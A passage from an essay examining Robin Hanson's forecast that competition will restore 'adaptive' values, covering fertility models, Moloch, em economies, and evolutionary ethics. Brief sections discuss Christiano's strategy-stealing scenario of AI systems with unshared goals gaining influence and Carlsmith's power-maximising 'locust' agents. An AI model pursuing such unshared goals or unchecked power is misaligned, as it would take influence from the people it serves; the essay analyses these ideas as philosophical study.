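It also assumes that everyone who grows up in the group stays. Suppose that a group has R times the fertility of the majority around it, and that a fraction d of its children join the majority when they grow up. For every child born to a member of the majority, a member of the group has R children, of whom R(1 − d) stay and Rd leave. The group gains on the majority as long as R(1 − d) is above 1. But the larger it becomes, the more recruits it sends to the other side, and eventually the two effects balance. The ratio of group to majority settles at:

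(R(1 − d) − 1) / (Rd)

With R at 2 and a fifth of its children leaving, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so the group ends up as 60 per cent of the population. If only one child in twenty leaves, it ends up as 90 per cent. If half or more leave, the group eventually disappears, even though its members have twice as many children as their neighbours. The same rule applied to the traditional and modern families in the imaginary town, with R at 1.5.

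| Group's final share of the population | 5% of children leave | 20% leave | 50% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the majority's fertility | 85% | 40% | None |
| 2 times | 90% | 60% | None |
| 3 times | 92.5% | 70% | 25% |

These figures illustrate the effect of people leaving and are not estimates for any real group. They assume that the rates never change, that nobody joins the group from outside, and that people who leave immediately have families of the majority's size. The Young Center reports that Amish families have five or more children on average and that at least 85 per cent of young people join the church. With about 1.6 children per woman in the United States as a whole, a rough calculation from these rates would eventually make the Amish about 78 per cent of the combined population. The remaining 22 per cent would hold something like present majority values, and most of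 them would have Amish ancestors.

A group can take over a population without growing. Suppose that majority couples have 1.2 children, the group's couples have 2.4, and a fifth of the group's children leave. The group's share of the population would still approach 60 per cent. But each of its couples would keep only 1.92 children in the group, so the group would shrink by 4 per cent a generation, and eventually the whole population would shrink at the same rate. The more fertile values would prevail, but nobody would come near subsistence. Hanson's forecast requires a group whose couples average more than two children who stay, not counting those who die early, until the world's spare wealth is used up.

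As in the case of the town, Hanson can reply that families who keep their children will outnumber the rest. Suppose that half the group's congregations lose 20 per cent of their children and the other half lose 5 per cent, and that new congregations resemble the ones they grew out of. After ten generations, the half that loses fewer makes up about 85 per cent of the group, and the average leaving rate has dropped from 12.5 per cent to about 7. But the pull of the majority can grow too, since teachers, employers and film-makers all have reasons to attract the young. The forecast depends more on whether selection outpaces that growth than on the birth rate, and Hanson's essay gives no evidence on whether it does.

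### Whether large families produce large families

The same uncertainty affects a dispute among demographers about whether fertility runs in families. If the children of large families tend to have large families, they will make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility should rise even without a separate sect.

Livestock breeders calculate the change in a trait from one generation to the next by multiplying its heritability by the difference in the trait between parents and the whole population. Heritability is the share of parents' advantage that their children keep. Suppose that women have 1.8 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. Because large families contain more children, the average child then grows up in a family of about 2.7 children, which is about 0.9 more than the average woman has. If heritability is 0.2, fertility rises by about 0.18 children per generation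 and passes replacement in two generations. If heritability is 0.02, reaching replacement takes about 17 generations, or some 500 years.

The United Nations had assumed in its population forecasts that fertility in countries with low birth rates would move towards a fixed long-run level. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced this assumption with a model from evolutionary biology in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer offspring. In their forecasts, fertility rises as people from larger families become a larger share of the population, and world population ends up higher than in the UN's forecasts.

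The Uppsala cohort gives a reason to doubt this, because people from large families were hardly more likely to have large families themselves. But the link between parents' and children's family sizes may be stronger when family sizes are falling less steeply than they were then. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) reports that the link is substantial and has been growing over time.

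In one model of cultural transmission, people adopt new lifestyles that affect how many children they have, partly from their parents and partly from other people. If a single new lifestyle lowers fertility, the decline is temporary. People who resist it have more children, many of whom also resist it, so fertility recovers. If new lifestyles that lower fertility keep arriving quickly, fertility can stay low, because each one spreads among the children of people who resisted the one before.

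Hanson blames fast cultural change for maladaptive values, but on this model the same change also protects those values from selection until it slows. He expects discovery to run out in the distant future, and the supply of new ways to live would presumably run down with it. The model therefore gives little support to his forecast for the next few centuries, but it is compatible with what he says about the next million years.

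Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to the argument from inheritance in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They show that the conclusion doesn't follow merely from children resembling their parents. People who inherit high fertility must also have enough children, and pass the trait to enough of them, to more than replace themselves. The group in the example above, with 1.92 children per couple, fell short of this threshold. A group that is above it now may not stay there.

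The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, who worked on that paper, have since made the wider case in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline, and they see nothing that would automatically stop the decline. They note that no country where lifetime births per woman fell below about 1.9 has since returned to replacement level.

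That record is good evidence against the quick recovery that Collins and Page predict. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's forecast, because it covers only two or three generations, and a group that makes up a thousandth of a country could double every generation for a century without visibly moving the national average. The record does undermine confidence that today's fertile groups will be the ones that last, since most populations that once had large families now have small ones. Inherited fertility therefore gives little reason to expect adaptive values to return within a few generations. Over thirty generations, though, Hanson's forecast requires only that one group stays fertile and keeps its children as members, and it would be surprising if none did.

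### Capitalism as a faster route

Hanson no longer relies mainly on such groups. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a May 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that capitalism will probably restore adaptive values, and that insular, fertile subcultures such as the Amish are what we might get if it is too slow. He uses "good" and "evil" to mean what societies praise and condemn.

His argument begins with foragers, who used norms to stop violent rivalry within the band. They considered it good to help and share, and evil to plot with allies to gain power. But in his view foragers grew cleverer mostly by plotting while appearing to serve the group. He sees the same pattern elsewhere, with selection strongest in the parts of life that people condemn. Predators evolved larger and more inventive brains than their prey. War did most to shape the cultures of farmers, and capitalism has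 done most to shape those of the industrial era. He says norms changed to accommodate these forces, so that farmers' religions came to support war and early industrial societies allowed money into more areas of life.

Then, from about 1900, the sequence broke down as competition between nations became the stronger force and put limits on capitalism. Since the Second World War, a culture that activists change quickly has limited both nations and capitalism. Areas of life that markets do not run, and where everyone must conform, have therefore drifted into maladaptive habits. Hanson expects capitalism to eventually tame the norms and bring in others that give it more scope. Before that, he thinks there may be a long and painful period in which much of what we value about our civilisation disappears, and civilisations might rise and fall several times.

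He says that even AI systems with human-level abilities would not directly solve cultural drift. But capitalists make, own and shape these systems, so he hopes for a quicker and cleaner transition to a world where capitalism runs most things. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he says he has become a bit more optimistic about solving drift, if such systems or brain emulations arrive before the present civilisation falls.

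The history is suggestive, but Hanson picked the cases, and the latest one goes against his rule. If the force with the strongest selection usually brings the others under control, culture should not have held capitalism back for eighty years. He explains the exception by saying that weak selection let people slide back towards forager attitudes, and that wealth, health and peace made them more willing to indulge those attitudes. But capitalism produced much of that wealth, and as long as it keeps succeeding, it will support the moral preferences that restrain it. Something else would have to weaken those preferences first, perhaps war, a long depression or population growth, and that brings the argument back to the fertile minorities.

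A reader of the second post argued that capitalism is itself maladaptive for people's genes, because the countries with the highest income per person have low birth rates, firms push their employees to put work before family, and advertisers sell things that compete with children for parents' money. Another reader replied that he was blaming capitalism for the effects of general prosperity. Either way, markets do not now reward people for having children. Hanson's remedies include "capitalists paying parents to make profitable kids". Investors who did so would want a legal claim on the children's later earnings, and Hanson expects capitalism to overcome the norms that would forbid such a claim.

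The same reader complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things, including a culture that spreads, a culture whose members have many children, and an AI system that earns money for its owner and so gets copied. Since copies count as successors, profitable software can be adaptive while the people who wrote it die out. Strong selection could therefore return through the market without bringing back large families, religion or any other value that once helped people to reproduce. Another commenter, writing with the help of an AI system, asked what anything would be adapting to, since firms and AI systems would keep changing the markets that select them. This makes it hard to predict which values capitalism would favour, but we can still expect it to favour some over others.

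### What holds a race to the bottom in check

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how competition destroys values. In the passages reprinted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he argues that people who compete for one thing will sooner or later find a way to gain an edge by giving up something else they care about. Those who do so win, and the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end everyone has the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Moontower Meta gives the example of a school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August so that pupils would have more lessons before the annual tests. Other schools then have reason to follow, and once all of them have, none has an advantage and the children have lost their August holidays.

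Alexander then asks why everything has not already sunk to subsistence, and he gives four reasons:

1. People have excess resources and can afford to do things that don't help them compete. Here he cites Hanson's dreamtime.
2. There are physical limits to what competitors can sacrifice. A slave-owner who starves his slaves or never lets them rest gets less work out of them.
3. Some competitions reward people for serving human values, as when firms please customers and politicians please voters.
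4. People coordinate, through governments, guilds, religions, friendships and much else.

He calls only the last of these a good reason, because he thinks technology will wear the others away. A reader's outline of the essay, posted under Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), explains how. Technology overcomes physical limits and uses up spare resources, and automation separates the economy from what people want. Technology can improve coordination, but it also gives every side in a conflict more power.

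The point about physical limits can extend beyond Alexander's example of slaves. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on Armstrong, compares human traits to the fur of polar bears. If the Arctic became warm, bears would gradually lose their fur, because growing it takes energy and they would no longer need it. He suspects that some traits we think of as basic to being human are similar adaptations to constraints. For example, people may be separate individuals only because they can't link their brains together. If technology removed that constraint, those who stayed separate might lose out to those who merged. The example is speculative, and he asked biologists to check the reasoning.

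Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Alexander that competition need not eliminate everything people value, because the most competitive mix may still include some of it. If a political party does best by offering voters 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance, competition will preserve the 20 per cent. A commenter answered that this is more likely to hold for political parties than for humanity as a whole, because a society that kept some of what people value might fall to one that kept none. Armstrong responded that a ruthlessly efficient society must also be highly coordinated, which might push it in other directions.

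Nintil thinks Alexander exaggerates how fierce competition is. Most dealings between people happen more than once, and people who expect to meet again have reason to cooperate. Firms must please workers and shareholders as well as customers, and they often merge or form cartels when competition becomes ruinous. They can also anticipate problems and learn from each other, which natural selection cannot do. Nintil also cites research that found no race among countries to loosen pollution rules, even though one would expect it.

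Much of this evidence comes from rich societies, which limits what we can learn from it. Workers can turn down a bad job because they have savings and other offers, and customers can pay more for coffee from a farm that treats its workers well. People at subsistence could do neither. If Hanson is right that incomes will fall that far, several of Nintil's checks will weaken, and the excess resources Alexander describes will shrink. The ability to foresee a trap and agree to avoid it depends less on wealth. Poor villages have agreed for centuries on how many cows each family may graze. So the forecast depends largely on whether people with very different values can make and keep agreements, which is also the exception Hanson allows.

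### Copying the competitor's strategy

Even without any agreement, people who hold present values might survive by copying their competitors' strategies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which humans compete with AI systems whose goals they do not share. He hopes that if humans begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources and such systems with 1 per cent, humans should be able to end up with about 99 per cent. Whatever the systems do to gain influence, humans with equally capable AI of their own can do too, and they can decide later what to use the influence for. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where one can sometimes show that a player has no winning strategy because the opponent could have used it first.

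The idea also works for people. A couple who care about the world's poor could have seven children, work as hard as any rival, invest everything they save and raise their children to do the same. Their descendants would spend the proceeds on the poor once competition eased. If enough people did this, concern for strangers would be no less adaptive than a wish for power.

But it works only for values that people can satisfy later. A couple who want a small family can't adopt the winning strategy of having many children now and still have a small family later. Similarly, a generation that postpones leisure never gets it. Christiano restricts his claim to people's preferences about the long term, and accepts that those who care less about the long term will end up with a smaller share of influence over it. Most of the modern values Hanson lists, such as pleasure, leisure and self-expression,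 concern how people live now.

Imitation also has to last. The couple's great-grandchildren would need to remember why they were working so hard, and they might not. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people who want something for its own sake may have an advantage over those who want it only as a means. If so, descendants who came to love growth itself would tend to outdo those who still planned to stop one day.

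Carlsmith gives several other reasons why people with good values might be unable to match their rivals. They may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may cause so much suffering that they would rather lose than use it. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, while their rivals have nothing comparable to defend. They may also spend resources to ensure that their successors share their values, which rivals who do not care what their successors value need not do.

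### Rivals who would refuse any agreement

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong, which he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, and each keeps building only because the other does. A treaty that both trust would make both better off. He is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody favours the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

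Agreement fails when one side does not see the outcome as a loss. Carlsmith imagines power-maximising "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose such an agent could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner by burning up the one it is in. Even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would find this wasteful, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and would sign a treaty against it. The locusts would not, because they like burning galaxies in order to spread. They would not sign an arms treaty either. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. It remains open whether such agents would be as bleak as the name implies, and whether anyone should stop them from arising.

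The fertile groups in Hanson's forecast fall somewhere between these cases. The Amish want to live by their faith, and large families come with it, but they don't value growth for its own sake. In principle, others could offer such a group something it wants, such as land or freedom from interference, in return for a limit on births. But parents who believe that God wants them to have children may refuse any such trade, as a locust would. A limit would then hold only if the group's neighbours were strong enough to impose it by force.

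They might not need to impose anything if it is easier to defend a territory than to conquer one. Carlsmith says people often assure him this will be true of wars in space, and he is struck by their confidence. If they are right, a society that values small families and long holidays could hold on to what it has with a modest army while its neighbours multiplied. It would still need enough children or recruits to replace its members. Its values would count as maladaptive because its share of all people would keep falling, but the number of people who held them need not fall.

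## Working out what adaptive descendants would care about

Whether anyone should welcome the return of adaptive values depends on what those values turn out to be. Competition could favor people who love their children, keep their promises and work long hours, much like many of our great-grandparents. It could also favor machines that copy themselves and feel nothing, which most of us would call a catastrophe.

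### Sorting present values

For each present value, one can ask whether acting on it would help its holders more than it hinders them under strong competition, and whether something that uses fewer resources could do the same job. *Technology will destroy human nature* uses Spiegelman's monster to show why such substitutes matter. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept the genetic material of a virus in test tubes with everything it needed to be copied. The strands no longer had to infect anything, and shorter ones copied faster. After 74 transfers, the dominant strand had lost more than four-fifths of its length. The essay predicts that people will shed traits in the same way once technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful.

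| Present value | Likely fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Care for one's own children and kin | Kept | Neglected children leave few descendants |
| Cooperation with partners | Kept | Teams that work well together outproduce those that quarrel |
| Honesty | Reshaped | It pays where partners can check and remember, and less where nobody finds out |
| Curiosity | Reshaped | It pays only for knowledge that someone can use |
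| Leisure and play | Reshaped, or lost if minds stop tiring | Rest restores a tired worker, and a tireless one has no need of it |
| Concern for distant strangers | Mostly lost | They can rarely repay help |
| Concern for animals | Mostly lost | Animals can't repay kindness or punish cruelty |
| Preference for small families | Lost | It directly reduces the number of descendants |

These placings are inferences, and some could be wrong. If distant descendants have few discoveries left to make, as Hanson expects, curiosity about physics would bring little advantage, while curiosity about rivals and customers would still be useful. In *This is the Dream Time* he also expects complete introspection to become feasible. If people could let a partner inspect their minds, honesty might become more valuable than it is now, because honest people could prove they were honest.

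Some forms of concern for strangers would survive better than others. Peaceful trade with foreigners is profitable, so tolerance of that kind could survive, but sending money to people one will never meet brings no return. In *On Evolved Values* Hanson considers someone who builds a useful bridge for everybody. If building it reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever led her to build it, such as her genes and upbringing, fewer people like her will exist later. But if grateful neighbours help her children find jobs and good marriages, her generosity may spread. Strong selection would therefore tend to preserve generosity that is local and visible to others.

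Econlib (2013) quotes Hanson's own view that morality will probably become more like that of traditional farmers than like that of rich people today. This agrees with most of the table, since farmers valued kin, neighbours and hard work, and many of them tolerated slavery. It fits less well if the successors are software, because much of farmers' morality concerned marriage, chastity and inheriting land, which would matter little to a being that reproduces by copying itself.

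### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson goes further than predicting a return to farmers' morality. He begins by noting that evolution selects brains for habits that help their owners leave descendants. Such creatures need not have true beliefs or want descendants, as long as, in the environment where they evolved, they behave as though they did.

Suppose a father believes that a river spirit drowns children who swim at dusk, and wants to keep the spirit content. His neighbour wants grandchildren and knows that crocodiles feed at dusk. Both men keep their children out of the water, so both do equally well. If both families then move to a city, the first father's wish to please the spirit gives him no reason to keep his children off the road, but the second can work out that he should because he wants grandchildren.

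Hanson thinks that humans are still mostly like the first father. Our brains are general enough to reason about our values in the abstract, but we have not taken this very far, and what we want still comes from a "big mess of opaque habits and desires". He argues that a simple, explicit aim would guide action better in diverse and changing environments. With enough further evolution, our descendants will therefore probably know that they simply value having more descendants.

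He thinks this holds whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and under almost any form of government. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour those who please the mobs. If a democracy or a dictator decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over whoever decides. In each case, pleasing those in power is only a means to having more descendants. He leaves some details open, such as whether distant descendants count as much as near ones, and how people would weigh a risk that threatens all their descendants at once.

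Low fertility in rich countries supports part of the argument. Korean parents spend heavily on schooling, but someone who wanted descendants directly could look at the Swedish figures and have a fourth child instead.

But explicitly aiming to leave more descendants also has drawbacks. Researchers needed some ninety years of records on the Uppsala families to learn which choices left more descendants, and parents have to choose long before that. People already live everywhere from the Arctic to the Sahara, mostly by copying their neighbours' habits rather than calculating which ones leave the most descendants. Varied environments therefore don't favour the explicit aim unless conditions also change faster than people can find and copy good habits, and Hanson expects the distant future to be stable. The fastest-growing groups now, such as the Amish, have large families because of their faith,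 not because of the motive he predicts.

People might also be reluctant to trust someone who openly valued them only as a means. Most parents would love a daughter no less if she learned at twenty that she couldn't have children. A parent who valued only descendants would then care about her only for what she could do for her siblings, and she would probably notice. If families held together by sincere love cooperate better, selection may favour that love even in people who know why they have it.

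Hanson allowed for something like this in a caveat he added to the post later the same day. There may be many possible equilibria, or stable arrangements in which nobody gains by behaving differently, and in some of them maximising reproduction may also serve other values. Suppose the families in a district refuse to let their children marry into any household that turns away beggars. Feeding beggars then helps people have grandchildren, and the district's most successful parents will be generous. Hanson warns that people may find it hard to keep up such conditions for long, and that the equilibrium itself might drift towards other values. For example, a few families who dropped the rule might do better by marrying among themselves. The caveat gives us reason to think the content of adaptive values is less fixed than the main prediction implies, but no reason to expect that we will like it.

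### Whether life near subsistence can be happy

People might accept the loss of some values more easily if their descendants were happy. Hanson wrote in 2009 that they would be "basically happy" near subsistence, but he gave no argument for it. *The Age of Em* describes one such world in more detail. According to a passage reprinted on Econlib, brain emulations, or ems, can copy themselves to fill any vacancy, so wages should fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs them. Ems would work most of the time and live mainly in virtual reality, which Hanson describes as beautiful and free of hunger, cold, dirt and disease.

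An em's poverty is therefore a shortage of free time, not of food. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor judges most ems to be so comfortable that calling them needy seems wrong. In a comment under the review, a writer who is apparently Hanson guesses that a typical em would be about 10 per cent above subsistence. On the simplest reading, ten hours' wages would pay for eleven hours of running time, which would leave the em one hour in eleven for everything else, including any rest it needs.

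The economist Bryan Caplan was more cheerful in a 2009 reply on Bet On It, *Good News About Subsistence*. He argued that entertainment, art and science will keep getting cheaper relative to children. Descendants at "subsistence" would be poor only because they spent nearly everything on children, and anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of fun. On this view, they toil because they care about children much more than we do, not because anyone forces them to.

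Caplan's argument works better for people whose wages comfortably cover their living costs than for ems. A film may cost an em almost nothing, but the em also has to pay for the hardware it runs on while watching, and hardware is the largest part of its budget. Under the selection that Hanson describes, descendants who chose to have one less child so they could pay for fun would become rarer with each generation.

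Caplan later raised a different objection to the em world (Econlib, 2016). He argued that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen fraction of humans, and asked why they would not choose the most robot-like ones. These would be humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, content to serve without complaint. If he is right, much of the book's detail about em life is wrong, because Hanson infers it from how typical humans behave. But the objection doesn't undermine the claim about happiness, because Caplan's ems are content, and an employer who picks workers for their output has some reason to pick those who enjoy the job. These ems would still lack friendships, hobbies and most other things their human originals cared about.

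Hanson also reminds readers who find such wages frightening that nearly all humans lived on them until about two hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. This shows that life near subsistence is normal, but it doesn't show that people enjoy it. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty* (2017), which draws on a worldwide Gallup poll, reports that people in poverty do not romanticize it. In the 2024 World Happiness Report, which also uses Gallup's data, Finns rated their lives at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, and Afghans at about 1.7. War accounts for some of the gap, but Sierra Leone averaged only about 3.2 after two decades of peace.

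Some evidence points the other way. Slate Star Codex's *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016) collects surveys in which Chinese people, especially the poorest, became less happy while their incomes soared. It also discusses several Latin American countries that are poor but happy. Cold Takes' *Hunter-gatherer happiness* examines a survey in which hunter-gatherers averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale. Its author finds this suspiciously high, suspects it has something to do with how people understood the questions, and would want dozens of similar studies before believing it.

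The Chinese result has met similar doubts. A writer on Econlib points out that many Chinese people suffered hunger and untreated illness in the 1970s, so surveys that show no benefit from ending these may not measure everything that matters. Richard Easterlin, the economist whose work made the puzzle famous, and his colleagues later attributed the fall largely to unemployment and a shrinking safety net. That explanation does not help Hanson, because people near subsistence have no savings to fall back on. The Latin American countries do not help him either, because most of them are many times richer than a subsistence economy.

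On balance, the evidence suggests that people can be cheerful without much money, but that most people near subsistence rate their lives poorly. This evidence is less relevant to beings who never fall ill or go hungry, so Hanson's claim is easier to believe of ems than of biological descendants who live like today's poor. Evolution might also change how happy people are at a given income. Pleasure and pain can help creatures choose between actions as long as some things feel better than others, even if life does not feel good overall.

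### Worlds without play or experience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that we could lose more than comfort. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two scenarios in which competition eliminates what makes life worth living. He presents them as possibilities, not forecasts. Both involve minds that run on computers and can copy themselves.

In one scenario the minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom notes that humans enjoy jokes, music, sport, conversation and love because a taste for them was adaptive in the past, but he sees no guarantee that it will remain so. In future, the most adaptive way of life may be endless dull labour to improve some measure of output by a tiny fraction. Agents who spent resources on hobbies would then lose ground to those who spent everything on growth.

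Joe Carlsmith gives a simpler version of this in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 podcast interview. Competing firms still give their staff holidays because rested people work better. If digital minds can work just as well without holidays, the holidays disappear. He fears that the same could happen to everything else we value. Beauty or joy may be partly correlated with power, but the most powerful arrangement is unlikely to be the most joyful one. Similarly, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is not the best player.

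One reply to Bostrom is that humour and art are useful because they show off wit, skill and good health, which are hard to fake. This may be why people admire them. But Hanson's prediction of complete introspection weakens the reply, because an employer or suitor who could inspect a mind directly would not need jokes as evidence of wit.

In the other scenario, Bostrom imagines minds replacing their own mental skills with ones bought from specialists. If a specialised module does arithmetic faster, it makes sense for a mind to stop doing its own, and then to stop using its own memory and planning for the same reason. Modules that connect through a common standard may work better than the tangled wiring of a single brain. The result might be a very rich and complex economy in which nothing is conscious and nobody is left to benefit.

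The scenario assumes that splitting up a mind keeps making it more efficient. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, with language, mathematics and judgement closely joined. Firms are a partial comparison. They buy many services from outside but keep a good deal of work in-house, because finding suppliers, explaining the task and checking the result all take time. If the same is true of thinking, some integrated minds would survive. But their survival would not show that integrated minds must be conscious.

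### What a world of power-maximisers would contain

Carlsmith's view lies between Hanson's and Bostrom's. He agrees that agents who value growth for its own sake might win, but he thinks people are wrong to picture them as something like locusts or cancer. Locusts strip a field without planning for the next harvest, a cancer kills the body it lives in, and neither can develop the technology to spread through space. Agents that could outcompete everyone across a galaxy would need extreme intelligence, a very good understanding of the universe and extraordinary technology. They would also have to keep learning, since a rival might find something better.

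His interviewer suggests that their industry would be complex, with factories supplying other factories, rather than a uniform goo. Carlsmith thinks this is probably right but finds little comfort in it. If he saw a universe full of detailed machines, he would want to know about the minds running them and whether those minds matter morally. He expects biological brains to do a tiny fraction of the computation in an advanced civilisation, so nearly all the value of such a future could depend on the answer.

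Part of the answer concerns what a conscious mind can be made of. Carlsmith imagines someone who opens his head and finds that his brain is a computer made of gold. If engineers built another from silver and ran exactly the same program, it would behave identically and report the same experiences, because no step in the program checks for gold. Carlsmith concludes that if the gold brain is conscious, the silver one is too. He is more cautious about extending this to human brains, which may depend on the chemistry of their parts in ways that no substitute could copy.

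The argument shows at most that consciousness could survive a change of material. Competition would also rewrite the program, as it shortened Spiegelman's strands, and two programs that do the same job need not both be conscious. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, as Carlsmith thinks possible, a world of power-maximisers would be full of experience. If consciousness depends on some quirk of how human brains do that modelling, competition could eliminate it, as it could the holidays. Joy seems even easier to lose, because a being could pursue a goal tirelessly without enjoying it.

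Carlsmith also rejects the hope that very intelligent winners would discover what is good and then pursue it. The hope depends on moral realism, the view that some moral facts are true whatever anyone thinks. Even if there are such facts, he says, selection could favour minds that ignore them. He compares this with mathematics, where being right usually brings power because good mathematics leads to good engineering. If being wrong about one branch of mathematics brought more power, strong enough selection would produce minds that were wrong about that branch and brilliant at the rest. The winners might also know what is good and be too weak-willed to act on it. The hope is better founded if competition ends before it has worn away the motive to do good, because the winners could then stop and reflect.

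### Where facts would settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Hanson and a sceptic could learn whether an explicit wish for descendants outperforms love and habit by comparing the two in many changing environments, though this might take centuries. Engineers could find out whether the most efficient minds are whole or split into modules. The number of free hours an em could afford depends on wages and the price of hardware. Whether a given machine is conscious is also a question of fact, but there is no agreed test. If two machines behave alike and only one has experiences, an observer may never be able to tell which.

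Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Caplan wrote in 2009 that, as far as he understood Hanson's view, Hanson cares about total welfare, not welfare per person, and so would deny being a prophet of doom. The income that keeps one person at twenty times subsistence would keep about eighteen people at 10 per cent above it. Someone who cares about total happiness may prefer the eighteen if their lives are at least mildly good, while someone who cares about average happiness will prefer the one.

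The em world raises a similar question about death, since most ems would be temporary copies deleted after a short task. Someone who thinks of each copy as a separate life will see a great many early deaths, while someone else may see one long life with some forgotten periods.

People disagree in the same way about Caplan's contented workaholics. The workaholics have lost nothing if contentment is all that makes a life good, but a great deal if friendship, play and love for its own sake also matter, and asking them how satisfied they are would not reveal that loss. Hanson calls the prospect of descendants who value only descendants one of the most disturbing predictions he knows, though he says he has long been used to the idea that our descendants will be strange. One of his readers replied that disturbing isn't the same as dystopian. The two could differ on this while agreeing on all the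 facts.

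## Deciding whether a forecast can be a reason to endorse

Suppose Hanson is right about what competition will do, and suppose we knew roughly which values it would restore. Someone might then reason like this:

1. Adaptive values will prevail.
2. Therefore we should welcome adaptive values.

Hanson doesn't argue this way outright, but his picture of dreamtime advocates who struggle in vain makes the step tempting. The conclusion does not follow. The premise is about which values people will hold and the conclusion is about which values are good, so the argument needs another premise to connect the two. People who find the step natural usually assume one of these:

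- Prevailing makes values good.
- Prevailing is a sign that values are good.
- Nobody can stop these values from prevailing, so we may as well approve of them.

Writers on evolution and ethics have argued over versions of all of these since the nineteenth century.

### Spencer's "more evolved" conduct

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made the best-known attempt to draw moral conclusions from evolution. *The Data of Ethics* (1879) starts from ordinary uses of "good". A good knife cuts well and a good umbrella keeps off the rain, so in these cases "good" means well adapted to an end. Spencer thinks conduct evolves as creatures get better at fitting their acts to their ends. The most evolved conduct preserves a person's own life, raises children who can live full lives, and helps other people do the same. We praise such conduct, so Spencer concludes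 that good conduct is the more evolved conduct. He also expected crowding to push people away from war and towards industry and mutual aid, which made the direction of evolution look attractive.

A sharp knife is good for cutting even when a murderer holds it. In the same sense, adaptive values are good for leaving descendants. To conclude that they are good in any further sense, one has to show that leaving more descendants is worthwhile. Spencer saw that he needed such a premise. He admits his judgements assume that life brings more pleasure than pain, and that a pessimist who denied this should blame people for prolonging life. But his premise is a claim about happiness and does not come from evolution.

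G. E. Moore pointed out in the chapter "Naturalistic Ethics" of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that even this premise is not enough, because a small amount of intensely pleasant life might contain more pleasure than the largest amount of life that is barely worth living. In the choice between one rich person and eighteen people near subsistence, if each of the eighteen gets one unit of happiness a day, someone who cares only about total happiness should prefer the smaller population if the rich person gets thirty units, and the larger if the rich person gets only ten. Learning which population will win the competition doesn't help her decide between them.

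### Huxley's thief and his lichens

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked this way of thinking in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He agreed that moral feelings had probably evolved, but argued that immoral feelings had too, so an appeal to evolution could justify either. He said, "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

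This argument works well against people who think a feeling is right because it evolved, but less well against a forecast. Evolution produced both the thief and the philanthropist, but Hanson predicts that selection will favour some of their traits over others, so a moral futurist can say which traits to follow.

Huxley's other argument deals with this by distinguishing "fittest" from "best". Which creatures are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and the tiny organisms that turn snow red, but they would be no better than the oaks and foxes they replaced. Similarly, Hanson's forecast describes the values that suit life near subsistence with unlimited reproduction. If a government limited births, or if minds stopped needing rest, different values would win. Someone who endorsed the winner in each case would be basing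 her morality on conditions such as the price of computer hardware.

Huxley then went too far by claiming that good conduct is in all respects opposed to the conduct that brings success in the struggle for existence, and that society makes moral progress by combating evolution. If that were true, Hanson's forecast would be a reason to condemn adaptive values. But parents who feed their children are doing what selection favours, and they are right to do it. Huxley's own lecture contains another counterexample, since he observes that wolves could not hunt in packs if they attacked each other during the chase. The American philosopher John Dewey replied in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that people have to be fit for life in a society, where the considerate often do better than the ruthless. His reply works as long as their society keeps rewarding consideration.

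The essayist Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), worried instead that humanity might lose a fight against the cosmos. His doubt about whether resistance would succeed has no bearing on whether it would be right. Huxley kept the two questions separate. He expected life on Earth to decline eventually but still thought it our duty to improve things while we can.

### Moore's argument and what survives without it

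Moore thought that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define in other terms. He called it the "naturalistic fallacy" to identify goodness with a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He argued that, whatever property one picks, people can still sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. Asking whether bachelors are unmarried shows that one has not understood the word "bachelor", but a person who understands every word can ask whether the values that will prevail are good, and the answer may well be no.

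Moore also made a simpler complaint, that Spencer argues at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved and then claims to have shown that they are ethically better, without noticing that he left out the step between. Moore allows that Spencer's language is loose and that Spencer mostly treats pleasure as the standard of what is good, so the complaint applies to some passages but not to the whole theory.

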